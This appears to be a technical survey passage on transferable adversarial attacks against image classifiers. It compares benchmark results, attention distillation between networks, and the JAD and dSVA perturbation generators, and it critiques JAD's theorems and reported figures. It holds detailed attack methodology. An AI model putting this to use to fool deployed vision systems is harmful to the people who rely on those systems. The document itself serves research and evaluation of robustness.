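Papers that introduce an attack often compare it with weak or poorly tuned alternatives. The 2026 benchmark reduces this problem by testing attacks on the same images with the same budget and, for untargeted iterative attacks, the same number of steps. The table shows success rates for perturbations made on ResNet-50. PiT is a transformer like ViT, but it reduces its grid of patches in stages.

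| Attack (success rate, %) | Type | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative sign steps | Gradient | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| With momentum | Gradient | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 |
| MEF | Gradient | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 80.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | Attention | 35.8 | 19.2 | 7.6 | 11.9 |
| FIA | Feature | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 19.9 |
| NAA | Feature | 61.6 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 29.6 |
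| BFA | Feature | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 73.2 |
| BSR | Input transformation | 96.8 | 90.8 | 54.3 | 79.9 |
| OPS | Input transformation | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| DRA | Modified surrogate | 96.8 | 95.0 | 75.3 | 77.7 |

MEF searches for perturbations that keep working when the image changes slightly. OPS is the benchmark's strongest input-transformation attack, and DRA retrains the surrogate to bring its gradients closer to those of the data distribution. None of the three relies on an attention map, and all beat every attention- and feature-based attack in the table on all four targets. The benchmark does not test Attack on Attention.

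FIA's success rate is higher than the momentum attack's on the CNNs, by 13 points on VGG-16 and three on Inception-v3, but lower on the transformers, by about two points on ViT and three on PiT. FIA's weights more likely identify features that CNNs with similar designs tend to share than features that all accurate classifiers use, since attacking the latter should have made the transformers easier to fool as well. NAA makes its larger gains on the transformers, even though it fooled its own surrogate only 84.7% of the time. A different estimate of feature importance can therefore improve transfer between families, but NAA's success rates on the transformers are still low.

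FIA's gain on Inception-v3 was also far larger in the original paper, where success rose from 57.2% to 85.3% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The benchmark's three-point gain came from ResNet-50. The difference in surrogate may explain part of the gap, as may the choice of layer and other settings, so a single pair of published numbers is a poor measure of how much feature importance contributes.

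BFA shows that feature-based attacks can be strong. Its success rate on ViT is 52.7%, more than four times FIA's. It takes its weights from images produced during the attack, separates features that support the label from those that count against it, and suppresses features that seem specific to the surrogate. Rather than finding a better location, these refinements concern the direction and generality of the change, which were also crucial in the first-order analysis of transfer.

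Two other attacks in the benchmark test the role of location more directly. One makes the surrogate focus on critical regions of the image, and fooled ViT 14.2% of the time. The other learns a mask that removes regions only the surrogate relies on, and fooled ViT 15.2% of the time. The momentum attack alone had a success rate of 14.5%, so steering the surrogate towards supposedly general regions, or away from regions that only it relies on, made almost no difference on ViT.

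The benchmark also includes an attack that targets the regions a transformer surrogate attends to. Perturbations made on ViT fooled VGG-16, a CNN, 87.0% of the time, but PiT only 13.3% and Swin 8.4%. If shared attention drove transfer, one would expect the other transformers to be at least as vulnerable as the CNN. The result is therefore hard to explain by shared attention alone, although it comes from one implementation of one attack, and VGG-16 is easy to fool in many of the tests.

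Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attention maps can serve as objectives for better transferability. Their results support this for some feature weights but not for the Grad-CAM term of Wu and colleagues. The comparison uses equal numbers of steps but not necessarily the same computation, since BSR in its original form calculates 20 gradients at each step and the momentum attack calculates one. Xiaosen Wang, the benchmark's first author, is also an author of the BSR paper. Neither limitation explains why the earliest attention-based attack in the table performs no better than plain iteration on either model family.

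## What attention distillation carries from one model to another

In attention distillation, a student network learns its task while an extra term in the loss pulls its attention map towards that of a trained teacher. An attack designer has to rely on two models happening to have similar maps, but distillation can make them similar on purpose, so researchers can test what else the models share once they attend to the same places. If the student also acquired the teacher's features and weaknesses, that would considerably support the shared-region hypothesis.

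### Matching maps between CNNs

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, introduced the method for CNNs. Their main version of the map needs neither a gradient nor a class label. At each position in a layer, it adds up the squared responses of all the channels:

$$Q = \sum_k (A^k)^2$$

The score at each location is the sum of the squared channel responses, on the assumption that a strong response, whether positive or negative, marks something important. If two channels respond with 3 and 4 at a goldfinch's head and with 1 and 0 at a patch of sky, the head scores 25 and the sky scores 1.

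The student then minimises its classification loss J plus the distance between its maps and the teacher's:

$$L = J(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l}\left\| \frac{Q_S^{l}}{\|Q_S^{l}\|_2} - \frac{Q_T^{l}}{\|Q_T^{l}\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Here l runs over the chosen pairs of layers, and β sets the weight of the new term. Because each map is divided by its own length, only the pattern has to match, so a student with scores of 50 and 2 would exactly match a teacher with scores of 25 and 1. Zagoruyko and Komodakis stress that training depends on this normalisation.

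Attention distillation produced modest but consistent gains. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a small residual network's error rate from 8.77% to 7.93%, compared with 6.31% for the teacher. Training the student to imitate the teacher's full activations helped less, lowering the error to 8.51%. On ImageNet, attention distillation cut a ResNet-18's error from 30.4% to 29.3%, about a quarter of the way to the error of its ResNet-34 teacher.

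The attention map contains much less information than the full activations. The score at each position is the squared length of the feature vector there, so a teacher with responses of 3 and 4 gets the same score as a student with 5 and 0, or with −3 and −4. A perfect match therefore determines how strongly the student responds at each position relative to the others, but not which features it responds with.

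Zagoruyko and Komodakis also tried matching the two networks' input gradients, including their signs. This trains the student for gradient alignment, and would be the version most likely to pass on adversarial weaknesses. They tested it only for accuracy, on a thin CIFAR-10 network, with a single run per method. It reduced the error from 13.5% to 12.1%, while matching activation maps instead reduced it to 11.2%. Keeping the student's gradients small, without a teacher, reduced it to 12.5%, so most of the gain from gradient matching may have come from smoother gradients.

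Guo, Yan and colleagues later distilled class-specific maps, called class activation maps, in *Class Attention Transfer Based Knowledge Distillation* (2023). They argue that this makes a CNN better at finding the regions that distinguish one class from another.

### Copying and matching self-attention

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through self-attention. A teacher model can therefore supply the pattern of exchange while the student learns its own features. Li, Tian and colleagues did this in two ways in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024).

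In Attention Copy, the student does not compute self-attention weights. For every image, layer and head, it takes the teacher's table of weights and applies it to its own values, so both networks must run even after training. In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own weights, and the loss compares each row of them with the teacher's:

$$L = J(x,y) + \lambda \sum \Big(-\sum_j a^{T}_{j} \log a^{S}_{j}\Big)$$

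where a_j is the weight on patch j and the outer sum collects the rows, heads and layers (with some averaging). If the teacher's row puts 0.8 on the bird's head and 0.2 on the branch, the inner term is 0.69 for a student that splits its weight evenly and falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the student matches the teacher. After training, the student works alone.

The teacher was a large transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet images. A student trained without a teacher reached 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Attention Copy reached 85.1%, and Attention Distillation reached 85.7%, the same as fine-tuning all of the teacher's weights.

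Li and colleagues compared internal features layer by layer and found that their students were about as different from the fine-tuned model as a network trained independently from scratch was, so the students had not simply relearned the teacher's features. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned model raised accuracy to 86.3%, which shows that the two made partly different mistakes. The distilled student matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ImageNet but scored between 0.5 and 2.8 points lower on altered test sets, including drawings and unusually hard photographs.

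A heat map usually comes from one row of the teacher's tables, averaged over heads, and leaves out most of what helped the student. The full tables contain about 15 million numbers per image. When Li and colleagues replaced all the rows of each table with their average, so that every patch drew on the same places, accuracy under Attention Copy fell to 79.9%, lower than with no teacher. Averaging over the heads instead gave 82.2%.

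### A common grid for two model families

A CNN has no self-attention weights, so neither transformer method can connect it directly to a ViT. Matching the two families requires spatial maps on the same grid. One can average each 2 × 2 block of the transformer's 14 × 14 scores to fit a ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid, or enlarge the CNN's map. Attacks that distil a fused map into a perturbation generator also need a shared grid.

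The coarser grid hides differences in position within each block. A block where one patch has a weight of 0.08 and the other three have zero gets the same average as a block where all four have 0.02. Even a perfect match would mean only that the transformer's mixing proportions and the CNN's response strengths peak in the same 32 × 32 pixel blocks.

### When the teacher's attention hurts

Transferring attention can fail even between two transformers. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (May 2026), Qin, Yang and colleagues tested 20 pre-trained teachers from 11 families of vision transformers (ViTs). The families differ in their pre-training and in some details of their design. The researchers transferred each teacher's attention to a standard student of the same size, which they trained for 20 passes through ImageNet.

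Seven families helped the student under both methods: DeiT, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE, iBOT, SigLIP 2 and SAM. The smallest DeiT produced the largest gain, 13.9 points over a student without a teacher. The other four families (DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiT v2) made the student worse, by up to 5.1 points. The 2024 study had used none of these four as teachers. For representative teachers, the split persisted with five times as much training, on photographs of plants and animals, and on altered ImageNet test sets.

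Qin and colleagues attribute the failures to parts of the teacher's architecture that the standard student lacks. DINOv2 uses LayerScale, which multiplies each block's update by learned factors. CLIP has an extra normalisation step before its first block, and BEiT v2 uses both LayerScale and a bias that depends on the relative positions of two patches. Attention patterns that worked with these components may not suit a student without them.

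To test this, they added the missing components, with random initial values, to the student. The table shows the change in accuracy for BEiT v2, in points relative to a student without a teacher.

| Components added to the student | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.5 | −1.7 |
| LayerScale | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Relative position bias | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| Both | +17.9 | +10.2 |

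The other three families also switched from harm to benefit. The components alone do not explain the gains, because without a teacher they lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 points in the three models tested. For the small DINOv2, Attention Distillation scored 10.2 points above this weaker baseline and about seven points above the standard student trained alone.

This is strong evidence that architecture matters, since the teacher stayed the same while the student changed. It is less clear how the mismatch causes harm. Under Attention Distillation, the standard student matched the teacher's weights almost perfectly in the first nine layers but diverged sharply in the last three. Neither leaving those three layers free nor strengthening their supervision helped. The account of Attention Copy is also ambiguous. Qin and colleagues say that it freezes the teacher's projection weights inside the student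 and that the student's maps are then identical to the teacher's, but the same projection weights applied to different features would generally produce different maps.

The quality of the teacher's heat map did not predict whether a student benefited from the teacher's attention, and an accurate map was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient. DINO and DeiT were equally successful teachers, but DINO scored 79.9% and DeiT 51.6% on a test of how well a map locates the object. The unsuccessful teachers, DINOv2 and CLIP, scored between them, at 69.8% and 68.9%. Adding the missing components lowered the BEiT v2 student's score on this test from 68.2% to 51.6%, although its classification accuracy rose.

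### A near-perfect copy and its robustness

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (August 2026) examined a case with no architectural mismatch between teacher and student. He trained small transformers on 100 ImageNet classes in three ways, with three runs of each: from scratch, by fine-tuning a pre-trained teacher's weights, and by distilling only the teacher's attention.

The distilled students copied the teacher's attention almost exactly. On new images, the average divergence between their self-attention weights and the teacher's was 0.017, where zero means identical. The divergence was 1.65 for the fine-tuned students, even though they had started with the teacher's parameters, and 2.15 for the students trained from scratch.

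Ponnock then measured robustness as accuracy on altered test sets divided by accuracy on ordinary images. These sets contained new photographs, sketches and other renditions, and photographs chosen for their difficulty. When a standard stopping rule ended training, the distilled students trailed the fine-tuned ones by 0.058, 0.032 and 0.018. After the full schedule of 300 passes, the gaps were 0.004, 0.001 and 0.011, against a threshold of 0.01 he had set in advance. In a run he followed closely, the overlap between what different patches attended to had settled by pass 24, while robustness kept rising almost to the end.

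Fine-tuned students still did better on the difficult photographs, by 2.5 to 3.8 points in all three runs, while distilled students did better on artistic renditions. On images with synthetic corruptions such as noise, full training raised one distilled student's robustness from 0.645 to 0.707, but a fine-tuned student scored 0.755 and one trained from scratch scored 0.722. Ponnock had only one run of each for that comparison.

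He also changed the attention directly by adding a penalty that discourages different patches from attending to the same places. The strongest penalty changed the overlap in attention between patches by about half the difference between distilled and fine-tuned students. Average robustness changed by less than one point at every penalty strength, but the uncertainty was at least 2.6 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

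The training results are more persuasive. Students with nearly constant attention became much more robust, and their final robustness was close to that of fine-tuned students whose attention was very different. Ponnock concludes that the features probably account for the early gap, though he did not measure them directly.

### The same attention with different weaknesses

A simple model shows why matching attention need not produce matching gradients. Suppose a transformer's score for "goldfinch" is

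$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\, u \cdot x_j$$

where x_j holds the pixel values of patch j, a_j is a fixed self-attention weight, and u describes the feature that the model looks for. The gradient at patch j is a_j u. If a student has its teacher's attention weights but its own feature u_S, the gradient alignment over the whole image is

$$\frac{\sum_j a_j^2\,(u_S \cdot u_T)}{\sum_j a_j^2\,\|u_S\|\,\|u_T\|} = \frac{u_S \cdot u_T}{\|u_S\|\,\|u_T\|}$$

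Both models are most sensitive at the same patches, but the attention weights cancel when their alignment is calculated. The alignment therefore depends entirely on the models' features and can be anything from −1 to 1.

In a real transformer, a perturbation can also change the self-attention weights, as A-SAGE does. A student under Attention Copy would inherit this weakness, because it takes its attention weights from the teacher even on perturbed images. A distilled student might not, since matching the teacher's attention weights on clean images doesn't guarantee that its own weights will react to small changes in the same way. One could measure how much of the weakness transfers with attention by making perturbations on the teacher and comparing how often they succeed against distilled students and students trained from scratch. The transformer experiments above instead measured accuracy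 and performance under natural shifts and corruptions.

An experiment on CNNs shows that a student can learn from a vulnerable teacher's maps and still become much harder to fool. In *Adversarial Robustness via Attention Transfer*, Li, Feng and colleagues used an ordinarily trained network as the teacher. Such a network classified 95.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none after a 20-step attack at 8/255. The student trained on perturbed images while keeping its Grad-CAM-style map close to the teacher's map of the clean image. When the same kind of attack was made directly on the student, its accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 45.9% for adversarial training alone. The map term may not account for all of the difference, because the method also trains the student's outputs for clean and perturbed images to match. On CIFAR-100, the advantage over adversarial training was only 4.6 points.

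## Training a perturbation generator on a fused attention map

Attention distillation usually trains a classifier, but Joint Attention Distillation (JAD) trains a generator, a network that produces perturbed images. In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li and colleagues train the generator to match a single attention map made from those of two teachers, a CNN and a vision transformer. They expect this to direct perturbations to regions where both model families are sensitive.

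Li and colleagues posted the work as a preprint in September 2025, and *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* accepted it in 2026. The journal abstract has one more word than the preprint's and makes the same claims. The equations and results below come from the preprint.

### What the generator learns from

Li and colleagues first attack two classifiers, VGG-16 and ViT-base, with full access to their gradients. This gives them pairs of clean and perturbed images to train the generator on.

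The generator is a latent diffusion model, the kind of network behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z, and can decode a latent back into an image. Training adds random noise ε to the latent of a perturbed image:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z^{adv} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The factor ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t grows, so later steps contain more noise. The network learns to predict the noise ε. According to the equation, subtracting the correct noise recovers z^adv, the latent of the perturbed image, so the network learns what perturbed images look like. Li and colleagues instead describe this as learning to turn a perturbed image back into the clean one.

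The training pairs contain gradient information from both a CNN and a transformer, so a generator that only imitated them might fool both families without an attention map. Testing whether the map contributes to JAD's success would require training the same generator on the same pairs without the map, then comparing the two generators on models other than the two teachers.

### A weighted sum instead of an intersection

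JAD takes Grad-CAM maps from VGG-16 and self-attention maps from ViT-base. The text describes only the transformer's last layer, but the fusion formula adds up several layers of each model. It rescales each layer's map to run from 0 to 1 and gives layer i of L the weight

$$w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}$$

Later layers therefore count more. If the sum covers all 12 layers of the transformer, the last one gets 15% of the weight and the first one about 1%.

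The next step combines the two models' maps. Each map gets a weight proportional to its average score s over the image:

$$A^{T} = \frac{s_{\text{CNN}}\,\tilde A_{\text{CNN}} + s_{\text{ViT}}\,\tilde A_{\text{ViT}}}{s_{\text{CNN}}+s_{\text{ViT}}}$$

Giving more weight to layer maps with higher averages tends to favour the less discriminative maps, although Li and colleagues say it emphasises the more discriminative one. Rescaling gives all the maps the same peak, so a map that spreads its scores widely has a higher average than one that singles out a small area.

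Suppose a photograph of a goldfinch has only four areas.

| Area | Head | Throat | Wing | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN map | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer map | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Fused map | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Product of the two maps | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maps average 0.3 and 0.6, so their weights are 1/3 and 2/3. Only the head has a positive score in both maps, but it accounts for 37% of the fused map's total. The wing scores nearly as high as the head, although its score in the CNN map is zero. Multiplying the two maps would have kept only the head, which the phrase "regions that are commonly sensitive across architectures" seems to require.

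A weighted sum of attention maps behaves more like a union than an intersection. Li and colleagues illustrate this, apparently unintentionally, with a photograph of a dog. The VGG-16 map covers a small part of the face, while the fused map is considerably broader, covering the eyes, the ears and the outline of the face. An intersection could not extend beyond the VGG-16 region. They count the extra breadth as an advantage, and it may be one, since other attacks also improved when they went beyond a single model's narrow map. But if the benefit comes from covering regions that either model uses, it isn't evidence that the two models share sensitive regions.

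### Four terms in the loss

The generator minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L = L_{\text{denoise}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{attn}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{pert}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{reg}}$$

The denoising loss is the squared error in the predicted noise. The other three use the fused map.

L_attn is the distillation term. The generator contains self-attention layers, so it has its own attention map, A^G, and L_attn is one minus the cosine similarity between A^G and the fused map. In the goldfinch example, a generator that copied the transformer's map exactly would have a loss of 0.04, while one that attended only to the head, the one shared area, would have a loss of 0.35. L_attn therefore penalises attending only to the shared region, which is what the generator should do under the shared-region hypothesis.

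L_pert is supposed to place the perturbation where the fused map is high. It rescales the map and the perturbation so that each sums to one, then compares them area by area:

$$L_{\text{pert}} = 1 - \sum_{j} \tilde M_j\, \tilde A^{T}_j$$

Li and colleagues call the sum a Bhattacharyya coefficient, a standard measure of how much two distributions overlap. That coefficient sums the square roots of the products, √(M̃ⱼÃⱼ), and reaches 1 only when the distributions are identical. Their sum omits the square roots, which changes what the loss rewards.

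| Where the perturbation goes | Loss as printed | Loss with square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Spread exactly like the fused map | 0.68 | 0 |
| Entirely on the head | 0.63 | 0.39 |

As printed, the loss is lowest when the whole perturbation sits on the fused map's highest point. In this example, that point is in the shared area, but it need not be. If the transformer had scored the head at 0.3 instead of 0.6, the fused map would peak on the wing, which has little or no weight in the CNN map, and the loss would be lowest with the whole perturbation there.

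Li and colleagues define M as the absolute difference between the predicted noise and the noise added during training. M therefore measures the generator's denoising error, not the difference between a clean and a perturbed image. The denoising loss penalizes this error everywhere, while L_pert influences where the remaining error falls. A network could therefore make its errors on the bird without placing an adversarial perturbation there.

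L_reg is meant to protect the background. It multiplies the difference between the perturbed and clean latents by one minus the fused map, so it penalizes changes in low-scoring areas more. According to the definitions, however, both latents come from the stored training pair, so the term would be a constant that the generator cannot influence. The software may use the generator's output instead, in which case the term would discourage background changes as intended.

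The later paper *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* also tries to shape the generator's internal workings, by aligning intermediate features in its early layers. It argues that earlier work concentrated on the surrogate's loss and neglected what happens inside the generator.

### Two theorems that do not establish the claim

Li and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the loss gradients of the two families have a non-empty overlap, a condition that a single shared pixel would satisfy. The hypothesis does not specify how large the overlap is or whether the same change would harm both models.

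In their theorem on joint guidance, Li and colleagues claim that perturbations trained with the fused map fool the two classifiers at least as often, in total, as perturbations trained with one model's map. Their proof relies on the assertions that the fused map identifies areas where the two models' gradients align, and that training concentrates the perturbation in those areas. The fusion formula does not use gradient direction, so it cannot guarantee alignment. No step of the proof connects the position of a perturbation to a wrong label. The inequality may hold in an experiment, but Li and colleagues do not derive it.

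A separate theorem concerns the distillation loss. It correctly observes that as L_attn approaches zero, the generator's map becomes proportional to the fused map. It then claims that this forces the generator onto the sensitive areas common to both models. The argument splits the fused map into a part where both models' maps are positive and a part where only one is, and says that the common part always has at least as much energy:

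$$\|A_{\text{joint}}\|^2 \ge \|A_{\text{unique}}\|^2$$

The goldfinch is a counterexample because the common part has an energy of 0.73² = 0.54, while the throat, wing and tail together have 0.73. Even where the inequality holds, a generator that copies the fused map reproduces both parts in the same proportion as the map, so copying doesn't favour the common part.

With real maps the inequality may hold more often, because the transformer's map is positive almost everywhere. A softmax gives every patch a positive self-attention weight. Rescaling sets the lowest weight in each layer to zero, but adding several layers together makes the total positive at most of those patches. This is unhelpful because the "common" region becomes nearly the whole area where Grad-CAM is positive, including places the transformer barely uses.

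In the last step of their proof, Li and colleagues assume without argument that the size of the perturbation at each position is proportional to the generator's attention there. But self-attention weights do not determine how strongly the output changes, in a generator or in a classifier.

### Transfer to both families

The clearest comparison of JAD with other transfer attacks uses a nominal perturbation budget of 16/255. The other attacks include L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply, and MuMoDIG, which averages gradients along a path of images. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, JAD fooled three transformers 81.08% of the time on average. MuMoDIG, the next-best attack, averaged 63.93%.

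That is a large gain, but the comparison is uneven. The competing methods used gradients from VGG-16 alone, while JAD's generator was trained using both VGG-16 and ViT-base, through the attention maps and the perturbed training images. The pattern of its gains is what one would expect from adding a second source model.

| Named surrogate | Targets | Best rival (%) | JAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Three CNNs | 93.02 | 92.29 |
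| VGG-16 | Three transformers | 63.93 | 81.08 |
| ViT-B | Three CNNs | 85.25 | 89.34 |
| ViT-B | Three transformers | 93.72 | 92.91 |

JAD outperforms the other attacks only on models outside their surrogate's family. On models within that family, it does slightly worse in both comparisons. (The preprint gives JAD's average in the first row as 92.79%, but the three results average 92.29%.) A fair comparison would be with an attack that used the gradients of both teachers but no attention maps.

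The role of the "surrogate" in JAD is also unclear. Li and colleagues say that training uses only VGG-16 and ViT-base, but the comparison has separate results for six surrogates, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The surrogate listed for each result may help steer the search when JAD perturbs a new image. If so, some of the transfer comes from that search rather than from what the generator learned about attention.

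Some of the figures also need caution. For the rival attack SIA, the results with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 as surrogates are identical to two decimal places on five of six targets, and the three averages are the same. Two different networks would hardly ever produce such a match, so one set of results was probably copied by mistake. JAD's results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate are 92.11, 86.84, 100, 89.47, 97.37 and 86.84%, all multiples of 1/38. This suggests that the test used only 38 images, in which case a single image changes the result by 2.6 percentage points. A result of 34 out of 38, or 89.47%, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 96%.

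With ViT-S as the surrogate, JAD's average for transformers includes its 100% result on the surrogate, while the averages for competing methods mostly exclude the surrogate. On the other two transformers, JAD averages 83.76%, compared with the reported 89.18%, and falls behind L2T at 88.98%. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, the same correction lowers JAD's average from 95.28% to 92.92%, which is still narrowly the best.

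The limit on pixel changes may differ as well. JAD limits the change to the latent before decoding it, which does not set the same limit on pixels. The autoencoder also changes an image slightly just by encoding and decoding it. Unless the software clips the final image to within 16/255 of the original, JAD could change some pixels by more than the methods it is compared with are allowed to. Measuring the largest pixel change in the published examples would show whether those images exceed the limit.

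### Results that depend on queries

Most of the main results come from a different setting, in which the attack may query the target up to 1,000 times per image. On ImageNet, JAD made each of the six targets misclassify more than 95% of images. ResNet-50 misclassified every image, after an average of 3.29 queries. These results show that the attack needs little feedback, but they don't measure transfer without queries.

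Li and colleagues describe the search in two different ways. In the text, the attack tries several candidates at each diffusion step and uses the target's scores to choose among them. In the pseudocode, surrogate models estimate the direction, and the attack uses the target only to check whether the image fools it. Li and colleagues chose five candidates per step based on ablation experiments, so 50 steps would take 250 queries. An average near three queries fits the pseudocode better, unless the search almost always stops at the beginning. Neither version uses an attention map at this stage.

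The gap between model families reappears when the attack must produce one chosen wrong label. The table averages JAD's success over three CNNs and three transformers.

| Dataset, targeted attack with queries | CNNs (%) | Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.8 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet | 93.7 | 51.0 |

On ImageNet, success was about 94% on each CNN but 57.14% on Swin-T, 48.72% on ViT-S and 47.06% on DeiT-B. Those three values could be rounded from 4/7, 19/39 and 8/17, so they too may rest on small samples. The gap between the CNNs and the transformers is still large, even though the generator had a transformer teacher and the attack could query the target. If the generator had found weaknesses common to both families, the success rates should have been closer.

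JAD still did far better on ImageNet than the other query attacks with targeted results, which stayed below 8% on every transformer. CDMA, a diffusion attack that was JAD's closest competitor on the smaller datasets, is missing from the ImageNet comparison because training it would have taken too long.

### What happened when the attention guidance changed

One experiment on CIFAR-10 limited the share of the image that the generator could perturb during training.

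| Share of the image open to perturbation | Success (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 80.86 | 2.87 |
| 0.75 | 76.21 | 3.06 |
| 0.50 | 74.45 | 3.67 |
| 0.25 | 59.27 | 11.25 |
| 0 | 32.81 | 16.01 |
| Shrinking from 1 to 0 during training | 88.30 | 2.08 |

With a fixed mask, every reduction in the open area weakened the attack, as the first-order analysis predicts for a per-pixel budget. Even with no area open, a third of the images fooled the target. The search at test time or distortion from the autoencoder could explain these cases.

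The shrinking mask beat the fully open one by more than seven points. Starting wide and then narrowing may help the generator learn strong perturbations before it concentrates them. However, the experiment did not include a mask that shrinks towards random areas, so the gain does not establish that the attention map identified the right areas. If such a mask worked equally well, the benefit would come from the training schedule.

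Another experiment varied the weight of the attention loss between 0 and 20. Attack success fell when the weight rose from 0 to 1, peaked at 5, and was generally lower at 10 and 20. The dip at 1 is hard to explain and may reflect chance variation between training runs. The targets were VGG and ViT models, the same two designs as the teachers, so the experiment did not test whether the map improves transfer to other designs.

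Feedback from the target also made a large difference. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, increasing the number of candidates per step from one to five raised the attack success rate on ResNet-50 from 72.86% to 92.86%. Ten candidates did no better than five.

Li and colleagues also tried using attention maps while perturbing new images, taking the map from a transformer when the target was a CNN and from a CNN when the target was a transformer. In some configurations, the attack succeeded less often with this guidance than without it. They concluded that the guiding map had shifted the generator's focus away from what the target used, and they dropped guidance from the final procedure. The final attack can therefore perturb the whole image.

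Their explanation is that guidance helps only when the guided regions closely match those the target relies on. This is sensible, but it considerably weakens the case for JAD, which is meant to attack models whose design is unknown. Without access to the target, an attacker can't check whether the regions match. If maps from the two families overlapped as much as originally hypothesized, guidance from the other family should rarely have been harmful.

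### A generator with no CNN teacher

If JAD's fused map is what makes a perturbation transfer between model families, removing the CNN's map should make the attack less effective against CNNs. The dSVA attack is a rough test of this because all its teachers are transformers. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, trained dSVA's generator on 1.28 million ImageNet images without using the labels.

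They used two base-size vision transformers that had learned without labels. DINO learned to give matching descriptions of different views of one image, which favours overall shape. MAE learned to fill in hidden patches, which favours local texture. For each clean image x and its perturbed version x′, the generator learns to make the transformers' internal features F as dissimilar as possible:

$$\min_{G}\; \cos\big(F(x)\odot S,\; F(x')\odot S\big)$$

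The features are DINO's keys and MAE's queries, both from a late layer of each model. S is a saliency map made from the class token's self-attention weights. It weights the features in the loss but does not restrict which pixels the generator may change.

The effect of S depends on how the cosine is calculated. If one cosine covers the whole image, a patch with twice the attention counts four times as much. If the software averages separate cosines for each patch, S cancels out because it multiplies both sides of every comparison. Wu and colleagues also multiply S by 100, which doesn't change the cosine in either case, apart from rounding.

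After training, the generator perturbs an image in one pass, with no feedback from the target model. The perturbation budget was 10/255, smaller than JAD's. The table averages the published success rates over six CNNs and five transformers. In all but one of the rows for competing methods, the surrogate is an ordinary ViT-B/16 trained with labels.

| Attack | Surrogate | CNNs (%) | Transformers (%) |
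|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, iterative | ViT-B/16 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| ATT, iterative | ViT-B/16 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| BIA, generator | ViT-B/16 | 34.5 | 13.2 |
| CDA, generator | DenseNet-169 | 85.9 | 41.0 |
| CDA, generator | ViT-B/16 | 84.7 | 63.6 |
| dSVA, generator | DINO | 78.8 | 45.9 |
| dSVA, generator | MAE | 83.4 | 48.1 |
| dSVA, generator | DINO and MAE | 91.7 | 63.6 |

With both teachers, dSVA fooled Inception-v3 89.73% of the time and VGG-16 96.78% of the time, without using a map, feature or gradient from any CNN. An attack can therefore fool CNNs without a CNN's attention map. The result doesn't rule out shared regions, since the transformers' saliency may fall on areas that CNNs also use, but it shows that an attack doesn't need a separate step to find the overlap.

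The transformers were harder to fool than the CNNs, even though both teachers were transformers. The attack success rate was 85.21% on LeViT and 81.37% on Visformer, two designs that mix convolutions with self-attention, but only 59.83% on Swin-B, 50.48% on PiT-B and 41.29% on MaxViT. If perturbations transferred mainly through similar attention, one would expect the transformers to be easier to fool than the CNNs.

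With transformer surrogates, CDA, an earlier generator attack that uses no attention map, matches dSVA's average on transformer targets but is seven points behind on CNNs. BIA, a generator attack that disrupts middle-layer features, does far worse than CDA with the same surrogate. What the generator learns to disrupt evidently matters a great deal, regardless of where the surrogate attends.

Training a generator may itself favour transfer to CNNs. With the same ViT-B/16 as surrogate, CDA fooled CNNs almost twice as often as the iterative momentum attack did. A generator is trained on more than a million photographs, so it has to learn patterns that work on many of them rather than exploit the quirks of one. The generator in dSVA and CDA is also a CNN, which might make it better at producing the local textures CNNs respond to. Training a transformer generator with the same losses would help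 to separate these two explanations.

Wu and colleagues chose the layer, the type of feature and the balance between DINO and MAE after comparing how well the perturbations transferred to the target models. This mild feedback from the targets probably inflates dSVA's figures somewhat. However, using both teachers beats using one by 13.7 points on average, which is too large a difference for the feedback to explain easily.

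### Whether the saliency map helped dSVA

Wu and colleagues trained each version of dSVA with and without the saliency map S. They report that on ImageNet, S helped when DINO or MAE was the only teacher and hurt when the teacher was the ordinary ViT trained with labels. When DINO and MAE were used together, S helped most on stronger models but sometimes slightly lowered the attack's success, mainly on models that were already easy to fool.

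The results on other datasets are more mixed. Wu and colleagues trained the generators only on ImageNet, then applied them to CNNs that distinguish bird species, car models and aircraft types. The table averages the success rates over three CNNs for each task. The patch step is the distance between the starting points of neighbouring patches, so a step of 8 pixels gives the transformer overlapping patches and a finer map.

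| Teacher | Patch step (pixels) | Without saliency (%) | With saliency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 16 | 57.4 | 51.8 |
| DINO | 8 | 61.9 | 39.3 |
| MAE | 16 | 39.7 | 51.8 |
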